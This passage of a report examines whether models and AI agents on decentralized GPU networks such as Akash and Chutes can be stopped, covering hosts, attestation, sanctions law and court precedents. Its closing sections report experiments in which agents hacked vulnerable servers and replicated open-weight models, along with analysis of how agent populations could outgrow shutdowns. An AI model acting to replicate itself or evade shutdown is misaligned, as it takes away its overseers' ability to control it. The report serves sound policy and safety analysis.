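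Akash also has fewer powers to divide, since it has no validators whose scores decide what providers earn and no subnets whose emissions someone could switch off. Its block producers can leave a customer's order, the resulting lease or a later deposit out of their blocks. As on Ethereum, a minority of producers could only delay these transactions.

A lease that was already running would continue even if every producer refused the customer's transactions, because the money is already in escrow and the customer sends prompts straight to the provider's machine. If a customer rents a machine at $2 an hour and has $480 left in escrow when the producers begin refusing their deposits, the model would keep running for another 240 hours, or ten days. A customer who expected trouble could deposit more in advance, but they would have more money at risk if the network changed the rules.

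To end the lease sooner, someone would have to persuade the provider to close it, or get an upgrade approved that froze the escrow account. Halting the whole chain might also work, because providers wouldn't get paid while it produced no blocks. But the machine would stay on until its owner decided to stop running it without pay.

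## Can hardware owners, chip makers and courts reach the network?

A node operator may want to keep serving a model that every gateway has dropped, but many operators rely on other businesses for space, power and an internet connection. A court can find those businesses much more easily than it can find an anonymous operator.

### Where are the machines?

The number of Chutes miners and the countries where they operate are unconfirmed. In its terms, Chutes (2026) describes them only as independent parties whose capacity "may change or end at any time." The outside companies that serve models without a TEE label may have their machines in the United States or elsewhere, including Asia.

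Akash publishes more. The dashboard that listed 645 GPUs also showed 73 active providers, an average of about nine GPUs each. In June 2026, the network had 61 providers. Its public provider list has fields for each provider's hosting company, the country the provider declares and the country its IP address suggests, so a researcher could count the machines in each country and spot some false declarations. The current breakdown is unconfirmed.

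Delphi Digital (2026), a crypto research firm, gives figures for some smaller networks. Darkbloom, which pays Mac owners to run models, had about 250 machines online at its peak. Inference.net had 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs, though the project itself supplied most of the evidence. Another project, c0mpute, split a 744-billion-parameter GLM model across seven GPUs in six US states and got about 30 tokens a second. This is far faster than Petals, although nobody had yet confirmed the speed with many users at once. Because all seven GPUs were in the US, a single government could have acted against every owner.

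The best measurements of where such machines tend to be hosted come from other systems. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) studied publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for serving open-weight models. These computers aren't part of a token network, and some owners probably exposed them by accident. Alibaba's network accounted for 8% of the observations, Hetzner's for 6%, and those of Tencent, Contabo and Linode for about 4% each. All five are cloud or hosting companies. The ten largest networks accounted for 42%, and more than 4,400 others shared the rest.

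The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the shares. If *N* networks had equal shares, the index would be 1/*N*. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives an equivalent number of equal-sized networks or countries:

Networks: 1 / 0.0243 = 41

Countries: 1 / 0.15 = 6.7

Someone trying to disconnect these computers would have to persuade dozens of hosting companies, but perhaps only a handful of governments. Blockchain networks are also concentrated in a few countries. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) found that more than half of the active internet addresses on the networks it studied were in the United States and Germany, and that over 80% were in nine countries.

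A count of machines can also understate how concentrated a network is. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) located many of the computers that run Ethereum's block producers. About half were in the cloud, but that half ran about 90% of the block producers, because one computer can run many. Home users could likewise make up half of an inference network's operators but do very little of its work, especially if customers mostly want models that need data-center GPUs.

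### How could a host disconnect a machine?

A government could order companies in its territory to stop helping anyone serve a particular model. A cloud company can suspend a node operator's account, which shuts down the rented machine and may delete the model file. A data center that houses an operator's own server can cut the server's power or network connection, but would normally have to give the server back. An internet provider doesn't control the machine, but it can block the machine's traffic or cancel the operator's service.

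The company first has to find the right machines. This is easy on Akash, whose provider list includes each provider's internet address and sometimes a contact email. Chutes miners don't publish their addresses, but a hosting company can see when a machine connects to Chutes' central server, even if it can't read the traffic. It could block those connections for all its customers at once, but it couldn't tell from the connection alone which model a miner was running.

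An operator who loses a rented machine can look for another cloud company, then download the model again. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take:

1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 10⁹ = 11,200 seconds, or about three hours

Finding the GPUs would probably take longer. Operators who own their hardware don't have to find GPUs, but they still need somewhere to put them. A server with eight data-center GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, which is too much for an ordinary household circuit.

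### What else do the machines depend on?

Delphi Digital imagines the US government banning American companies from serving a powerful Chinese open-weight model. In this scenario, the big clouds and gateways comply, GitHub deletes related files, and Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, eventually removes the model. Delphi argues that thousands of copies would already exist and that decentralized networks would serve them, because these networks have no central authority for the government to target.

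The argument about copies is convincing, since someone who has the model file no longer needs Hugging Face. Whether the rest holds depends on the network. For example, a Chutes miner with a perfect copy still needs the central server. Delphi itself tells investors to ask which steps in handling a request are decentralized, and several important steps on Chutes are not.

The table shows some services that many machines share.

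| Shared service | What could its owner do? | What would stop? | What would keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model library | Delete the model file | Downloads from that library | Copies people already have |
| Container registry, which stores packaged software | Delete a package or close an account | Installing that package on more machines | Machines that already have it |
| Domain registrar or registry | Disable a web address | Requests sent to that address | The GPUs, and any other address for the service |
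| Attestation service | Stop vouching for a chip | New proof that the TEE is genuine | Calculations on the chip |

Losing a container registry would matter less on Akash than on Chutes. Akash customers choose their own software and can get it from another registry, while Chutes builds and signs its own packages, so its miners can't simply replace them.

Chutes' website and its addresses for sending requests all end in chutes.ai, so losing that domain would disable them all. The company could set up a new domain, and developers would only have to change the address in their programs. But customers would need a reliable way to learn which new address was genuine, since scammers could offer fake ones.

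### Could a chip maker withdraw attestation?

Chip makers technically can, by revoking the certificates that Chutes' TEE models rely on. These models use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. An attestation is only convincing if the chip's maker vouches for the key that signed it, which Intel and Nvidia do by issuing certificates. They also need to be able to revoke a certificate in case someone extracts the key from a chip. Intel publishes signed lists of revoked certificates, and Nvidia has an online service for checking whether a GPU's certificate is still valid.

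The same mechanism could enforce a government order. Neither Intel nor Nvidia is publicly known to have revoked a certificate because of the model a machine was serving.

If Nvidia revoked the certificate of one GPU on Chutes, the GPU would still work and could keep running the model in its memory. Its attestation would fail the next time someone checked it against Nvidia's current records. Chutes would then presumably stop sending the machine requests for TEE models. If TAO Daily is right that Chutes pays only for inference with proof of a TEE, the owner would also lose their income from Chutes. They could still rent the GPU on Akash to a customer who didn't need attestation.

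A network could also change its software to ignore the revocation. But customers couldn't easily tell whether Nvidia had revoked the certificate for political reasons or because an attacker had the key, so they would have much less reason to trust the attestation.

Revoking one machine's certificate requires knowing which chip the machine contains. Attestation reports identify the chip, so whoever collects them could help list the chips. Shutting down the whole attestation service would require no list, but it would harm every other business that uses the service. A short shutdown might have little effect, because people who check attestations can save Intel's files and use them until they expire.

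Several networks rely on the same chip makers. According to Delphi Digital, Morpheus also uses Intel and Nvidia attestation, while Darkbloom depends on Apple. Adding node operators to any of these networks doesn't reduce its dependence on the chip maker.

### Can the US sanction code?

The closest US precedents come from the Treasury's 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash, a coin-mixing service. Six users sued over whether the service's smart contracts counted as "property" under a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest.

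The users won on appeal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit held that smart contracts nobody can change are not property under that law (Willett, 2024). Tornado Cash's developers could originally update the contracts that mixed users' coins, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

Willett reasoned that property is something people can own and normally keep others from using. Nobody could stop anyone, including the North Korean hackers who had prompted the sanctions, from using these contracts. The Treasury argued that its own definition of property included contracts and services. Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties and a service involves human effort, whereas this was just software. The lower court had compared the software to a vending machine, but Willett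 pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). The appeals ruling is binding precedent only for federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Congress could rewrite the law.

The Tornado Cash ruling would also do little for Chutes, which can shut down its own server. Bittensor's blockchain can also be changed, since two members of the Triumvirate can replace its software. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the court's reasoning wouldn't protect networks whose governing bodies keep some control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that making smart contracts upgradeable may expose them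 to sanctions.

A miner's GPU is property, but to block it under this law, the Treasury would need to show that a foreign person had an interest in it. The court didn't decide what would count as such an interest, or whether a decentralized project like Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the Treasury can sanction.

### Can prosecutors go after the people?

The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, continued after the ruling on the code. In August 2025, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), the court still hadn't ruled on his request for acquittal in late August. The retrial on the other two charges, which carry a combined maximum of 40 years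 in prison, is due to start on April 26, 2027.

On the sanctions charge, Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors accuse Storm of continuing to operate the service after the Treasury sanctioned it, which goes beyond writing code. A developer who publishes a program and leaves therefore seems safer than one who keeps running a website or collecting fees, but no appeals court has drawn that distinction in Storm's case.

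The DeFi Education Fund, a crypto advocacy group that supports him, argues that his conviction would allow the government to prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers. Whether it has become law is unconfirmed.

Storm's conviction is about moving money, so it doesn't directly threaten someone who only answers prompts. The more relevant question is how far people are responsible for what strangers do with their tools. His lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court ruling that Cox, an internet provider, wasn't liable for customers who used its service to pirate music. A node operator could make a similar argument, and it might be stronger if they couldn't read the prompts. But Cox was a copyright case, and a court might rule differently on sanctions or hacking.

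Tornado Cash also had paid operators, called "relayers." They helped users hide where their coins came from by covering the transaction fees for withdrawals, and took a cut in return. Like miners, they were independent and earned money from strangers. Neither the Fifth Circuit nor Storm's jury decided whether relayers broke the law. Chainalysis, an analytics firm that helped the government build its case against Storm, was itself a relayer, which Storm calls a double standard.

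Prosecutors have had more success against people who run an entire service. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Anonymous miners may therefore be easier to identify than they expect, particularly because the blockchain permanently records what Bittensor pays them.

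American rulings won't settle these questions in Europe. In 2024, a Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering.

### What does the law require of a node operator?

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a general license to run an open-weight model for someone else. Operators still have to follow other laws, most of which legislators wrote for different kinds of businesses.

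| Law | Main duty | Does it apply to a node operator? |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Don't serve sanctioned people or places | Yes, if the operator is American |
| US law on reporting child sexual abuse material | Report it after learning of it | Unclear; it covers certain communication and computing services |
| US copyright law | Remove infringing material after a valid complaint to keep a legal protection for hosts | Unclear, because a node mostly generates text and doesn't store users' files |
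| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services must deal with reports of illegal content | Unclear, for the same reason |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Protect personal data, and have a contract when processing it for someone else | Probably, if the operator can read prompts |
| EU AI Act | Among other things, mark AI-generated content | Probably not if the operator only supplies computing power, but possibly if they offer an AI service under their own name |

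Encryption helps an operator with the duty to report abuse material, because someone who can't read prompts or answers will rarely learn that a customer is generating it. Encryption helps less with sanctions, because the Treasury can fine an American who served a sanctioned customer without knowing it. Miners on Chutes depend on the company to screen customers and have no good way to repeat the checks.

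The EU's data protection law requires a contract with anyone who processes personal data on another party's behalf, which is difficult for an anonymous network. Chutes has no contract with its miners, so a miner who handled readable personal data would probably not meet this requirement. TEEs, which keep the miner from reading the data, might reduce the problem, but regulators could disagree about whether the miner is still processing it.

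Under the AI Act, the gateway is a more obvious target than the GPU owner because it offers the service under its own name. Chutes passes part of the compliance work on to its customers by making them label AI-generated content where the law requires it.

There is no known ruling in the US or the EU on how these laws apply to a node operator who serves an open-weight model for strangers. It is also undecided whether the US government could order people to stop running a model whose weights are already public. Operators would probably argue that such an order violated their freedom of speech, and the government would probably cite national security.

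### What happened when a court shut down LimeWire?

A court can rule against a company without shutting down the network its customers use. LimeWire was a program for sharing music over Gnutella, a network in which users' computers passed searches to one another without a central index. In October 2010, a US federal court ordered the company behind LimeWire to disable the program's file-sharing features.

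The market research firm NPD Group surveyed Americans who downloaded music from file-sharing networks. The share using LimeWire fell from 56% in the third quarter of 2010 to 32% in the fourth. The share using FrostWire, which other developers had built from LimeWire's published code, rose from 10% to 21%. LimeWire's drop after the court order was probably larger than these figures show, because the order came on October 26 and LimeWire had worked normally for almost four weeks of the fourth quarter.

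The rise in FrostWire suggests that many people quickly found another way to share files. But file sharing as a whole was shrinking. NPD found that the share of US internet users who downloaded music this way fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010. The court order can't explain all of that drop, because it came near the end of the period and people were also getting more legal ways to listen to music online. The evidence is consistent with legal pressure shrinking the network without ending it.

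Similar pressure would probably do more damage to an inference network. A LimeWire user needed only an ordinary PC and shared files for free, while a node operator has to pay for expensive GPUs. Gnutella's users could also keep finding each other after the company stopped, but Chutes' miners would stop receiving requests if a court shut down its central server. Akash is closer to Gnutella, since customers could still rent from providers in countries where the court's order didn't apply.

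## Would an AI agent on such a network be beyond anyone's power to stop?

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a crypto wallet, and work toward a goal over many steps. An agent with money could rent GPUs to run itself, and some people argue that nobody could then switch it off.

*Software That You Can't Shut Down*, a post on the venture capital blog AVC, gives an early version of the claim that no one could stop such an agent. It describes a hypothetical AI that teaches children to read and is banned by the authorities, but keeps running for as long as anyone maintains the blockchain it is part of. But the models on Chutes, Akash and similar networks run on GPUs outside the blockchain, and the blockchain can't keep those GPUs switched on.

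A better version of the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.
2. Some node operator will always be willing to run them.
3. An agent can pay that operator without anyone identifying it.
4. Nobody can order every operator to stop.

If all four are true, an agent that loses one machine may be able to find another, provided it still has money and a copy of its memory.

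### Can anyone recall the weights?

Developers almost certainly can't recall an open-weight model once it has been widely downloaded. Delphi Digital reports more than 5 million downloads of Dolphin, a family of uncensored open models, and its developers couldn't find and delete all of those copies.

A copy can also run without the machine it came from. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents copy an open-weight model onto other servers, where each working copy answered requests on its own.

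The premise fails for closed models such as Fable 5, as June's suspension showed.

### Will someone always run them?

Dolphin's developers also run a network in which GPU owners, including gamers, serve the models while their cards are idle. By the project's own count, the network has generated more than 3.2 billion text tokens. So some people will run models that the big labs probably wouldn't host.

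No government is known to have ordered Dolphin's operators to stop. Tornado Cash is a closer test of whether operators would obey such an order, because many Ethereum block producers kept including its transactions after the US imposed sanctions. But they could do that at almost no extra cost, while a GPU owner who serves a banned model may have to turn down safer customers. A few operators would probably keep serving it, but they might not have enough GPU memory for the model the agent would use.

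### Can an agent pay without a name?

In February 2026, an agent called Molty21 rented a server and bought AI credits with bitcoin, then used them to set up a second agent, AuTomek. According to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*, the company that sold the credits called this its first documented autonomous purchase by an agent.

Molty21's owner, Roland Bewick, said that no human intervened in the setup. He still played a large part, since he owned the agent and his recipe starts with someone giving an agent a wallet and a language model. AuTomek then worked in marketing for Alby, the company whose wallet Molty21 had used.

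The case shows that an agent can pay without a bank account, but not that it can stay anonymous, because Bewick announced the purchase on X. Both sellers were ordinary suppliers, not decentralized GPU networks, and either could have cut the agents off.

The developer Sigil Wen claimed to have built the first AI that pays for itself, improves itself and replicates without human help. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied that the models behind such "sovereign" agents belong to highly centralized companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. If either company closed the agent's account, the agent would need another model.

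*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, argues that agents can already buy inference without anyone's permission. It gives the example of Venice, which it says sells open-weight inference for cryptocurrency without requiring accounts. But Delphi Digital classifies Venice as a centralized service, so a company could still refuse to serve the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says more generally that a wallet lets an agent pay automatically but doesn't stop people from shutting down its model or servers.

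### Has anyone built an agent that people can't stop?

The closest case is Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue crypto tokens to raise money, and pay for their own inference. They run on a network that uses trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as evidence that agents can operate "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

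Yet people strongly influenced which agents survived. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), Marvin Tong of Phala Network developed the experiment. An agent could produce two "children" once its crypto token reached a set valuation, and the token's holders voted on what the children would be like. If the valuation fell too low, the agent "died" and its remaining money went to its parent. Buyers could therefore kill an agent by losing interest in its token. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that some agents did become extinct under market pressure.

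No one has confirmed whether any Spore.fun agent ran its own copy of a language model or whether they all bought their inference from someone else. No documented agent of either kind has kept itself running on a decentralized GPU network while people tried to shut it down.

Sealing an agent in a TEE mainly prevents people from impersonating it or taking its money. The developers of another agent, tee_hee_he, locked the passwords to its X account and crypto wallet in a TEE so that they couldn't act as the agent while it was running. They also set a timer for recovering access, according to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026). The machine's owner could presumably have shut it down at any time, and X could have suspended the account.

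Several parties can each take away something that an AI agent on a network like Akash needs. Stopping one agent therefore doesn't require the power to order every operator to stop, which perhaps no single party has.

### Buying answers or renting a machine

An agent can buy inference from a gateway such as Chutes, or rent a machine on a marketplace such as Akash and install its own copy of the model. In either case, the agent's controlling program, which decides when to call the model or use a tool, has to run on a machine somewhere.

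| What the agent needs | If it buys inference | If it rents a machine for its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A seller that accepts its requests | A GPU with enough memory, and somewhere to get the weights |
| A place for the controlling program | A separate server, which can be small | The same machine |
| Memory of its work | Files on the server, with a backup elsewhere | Files on the rented machine, with a backup elsewhere |
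| Tools | Websites and services that don't block it | The same |
| Income | Enough to pay for the text it processes | Enough to pay for every hour, even when idle |
| What would interrupt it fastest? | Closing its account or switching off its server | Ending its lease |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first level, a person pays for everything. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs but still stops if its host shuts it down, no matter how much money it has. At the third, it can set up copies of itself on new machines, and at the fourth it can also adapt its own code and strategies to new conditions. Having its own copy of the weights therefore doesn't make an agent persistent if the only copy of its memory and wallet keys is on one rented machine.

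### What would an agent cost to run?

Agents read far more text than they write because they reread their earlier work at each step. An agent that took 1,000 steps a day, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 2,000 at each step, would read 50 million tokens a day and write 2 million.

In August 2026, Chutes charged $0.44 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Khan. The daily cost would be:

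50 × $0.44 + 2 × $1.32 = $24.64

This is about $9,000 a year, not counting the server for the controlling program or any paid tools.

For about the same money, an agent could rent a GPU and run a smaller model. Air and colleagues put the price of one A100, an older data-center GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. One A100 can run a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. A version with 122 billion parameters needs two H100s, which cost $120 to $192 a day.

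An agent could earn that much, but it is far from guaranteed. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that reportedly made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about $29 a day, or about $4 more than the Chutes bill. They also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Newer models may do better, but Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

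A thousand agents would cost $24,640 a day, about twice what Chutes earned from all its customers in August. They would also process 52 billion text tokens a day, more than five times Chutes' traffic on OpenRouter on August 26 and nearly half that of Chutes, AkashML, io.net and Phala combined. Even if Chutes' disputed claim of 160 billion tokens a day were right, the agents would add about a third to its traffic.

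Smaller networks would struggle even more. Delphi Digital reports that Dolphin sustains about 9,400 text tokens a second, or 812 million a day. A thousand agents would write 2 billion a day, so Dolphin could handle the output of about 400 of them if it had no other customers. Darkbloom had served just over 600 million text tokens in total, which a thousand agents would use in about 17 minutes.

A large group of agents would be easier to notice on a decentralized network than at a big ordinary host such as DeepInfra. In November, a thousand agents would have added less than 2% to DeepInfra's traffic on OpenRouter. But a gateway's operator could notice the extra traffic and still be reluctant to turn away its best customers.

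### How well can models copy themselves?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave an early definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The term means the ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, and install and improve copies of oneself. The definition suits open-weight models because an agent can meet it without stealing its own weights.

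According to Air and colleagues, METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate kind of threat in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's estimate that this would require agents that can do tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

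That figure is now old. Air and colleagues cite METR for a doubling in task length roughly every four months. If this continued for 16 months after GPT-5's release, the length would double four times:

2.28 hours × 2⁴ = about 37 hours

By December 2026, that would be about one working week, which is still less than several weeks. This is an extrapolation, and success at software tasks doesn't prove that an agent can earn money or avoid being shut down.

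More direct evidence comes from RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an agent would need to replicate. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

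The tests include passing identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. An agent with crypto tokens could skip the identity check by using a marketplace like Akash. That would help the agent, but mostly at a stage where the models were already doing well. The institute thought real-world success was unlikely at the time and had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

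Air and colleagues told agents to both break into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up a working copy of an open-weight model. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. Both were copying a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 33% of attempts.

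In a separate run, this smaller model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction.

This is strong evidence that the copying itself is no longer a major obstacle. But the servers had no serious defenses, and the researchers supplied the GPUs and told the agents where to find their targets. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would be the main difficulty outside the lab. An agent that rented its machines wouldn't have this problem, but it would have to pay for them.

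### When would a population of agents grow?

Copying is only half of the question, because people also shut agents down. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a simple population model in which each agent tries to add more agents during a set period:

change in population = N × (κ × q − μ)

*N* is the number of agents, *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *κ* is the average number of agents each success adds. *μ* is the share of existing agents lost to shutdowns, lack of money or other causes.

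Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance per week of adding one agent, and 20% of the agents are lost each week. In the first week, the population gains about 100 agents and loses 200. It grows only if the success rate is above *μ* / *κ*, which is 20% here. Starting with more agents doesn't change this threshold, because gains and losses both rise in proportion to the population.

Collaboration changes this if larger groups are better at finding new machines. A group of ten agents might then die out while a group of 10,000 with the same abilities keeps growing, so testing a few agents could give false reassurance. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments, but nobody could enforce such testing on a network that anyone can use.

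They call this a toy model. It assumes that a larger population doesn't attract more attention and that computing power doesn't run out. Neither assumption seems reliable on networks this small.

Money could also limit growth. An agent that earned as much as the blog writer and paid Chutes' August prices would save about $3.93 a day, so it would need 44 days to save enough to cover one copy's costs for a week. If people shut down 20% of agents each week, only about a quarter would last that long, and the population would shrink. Under these assumptions, weekly losses would have to stay below about 10% for the agents to replace themselves.

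*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. This is true if new copies appear faster than people can remove the old ones. Agents that had to pay for every copy with honest work would find it hard to keep up with removals, but theft or a wealthy backer could make it easier.

### Is it good if nobody can stop it?

Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the NEAR blockchain, wants inference to run on a permissionless network with end-to-end encryption so that governments can't easily censor or monitor it. He told The Defiant that blocking a model amounts to "trying to police the thought". NEAR is building this kind of private AI, and its crypto tokens were worth about $2.9 billion in total in June, so he has a commercial interest as well as a political one.

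Haseeb Qureshi's reply is about how people use a model's answers. He compared a powerful hacking model to "a bazooka" and said he didn't want North Korea to have Mythos. Mythos is closed, but an open-weight model with similar abilities could spread through these networks. Qureshi's firm invests in crypto, and he considers censorship resistance one of crypto's main purposes, so his warning goes somewhat against his own interests.

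The delay before such a model appears may be short. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Jake Brukhman sees decentralized AI as a counterbalance to companies that governments can pressure. He told The Defiant that there is "a ton of demand for global permissionless AI", regardless of what the State Department thinks. His firm backs several startups that train models across scattered machines. Jesus Rodriguez, who has built and sold AI companies, replied that decentralized AI has never found a product that enough people want.

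The institute's results cast doubt on Rodriguez's claim that the quality gap is widening, at least on cyber tasks and for the open-weight models that the networks serve. He has a stronger case on the service itself, since even Delphi Digital, which is otherwise enthusiastic, sees no decentralized network serving the largest models at a competitive speed. The networks' low traffic also suggests that most customers don't yet value permissionless access enough to switch.

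Delphi's analyst calls it "inevitable" that people could still get a banned open-weight model, though he doesn't claim that this would be good. He discloses that he holds tokens of some of the projects he covers. He is much less confident about agents as customers. Someone still has to pay for their inference in the near term, and he calls the idea of agents buying it with their own earnings "a nice dream".

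Safety researchers worry about losing options even if the chance of needing them is small. *AI governance to avoid extinction* argues that humanity should have an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development if it decides to. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to focus on inference. A network that kept serving such a model would defeat that effort, though governments could still stop companies from training a more powerful one.

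Polosukhin objects that the same power lets a government ban products "on the whim", as he thinks the US did with Fable 5. Supporters of an off switch therefore need to explain who would control it and how people could appeal, while those who favor permissionless networks need to explain what anyone should do about an agent that is causing serious harm.

AI companies are working on their own ways to stop dangerous agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes layers of defenses that would detect suspicious agents and cut off the resources they need, since large AI systems have no single off switch. OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, but it can do this only on systems it controls, not on a stranger's GPU running an open-weight model.

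*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines last resorts, such as a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown, for stopping a catastrophic AI that had already spread around the world. No government would sensibly use such measures against a few agents on Akash when it could first ask their providers to end the leases.
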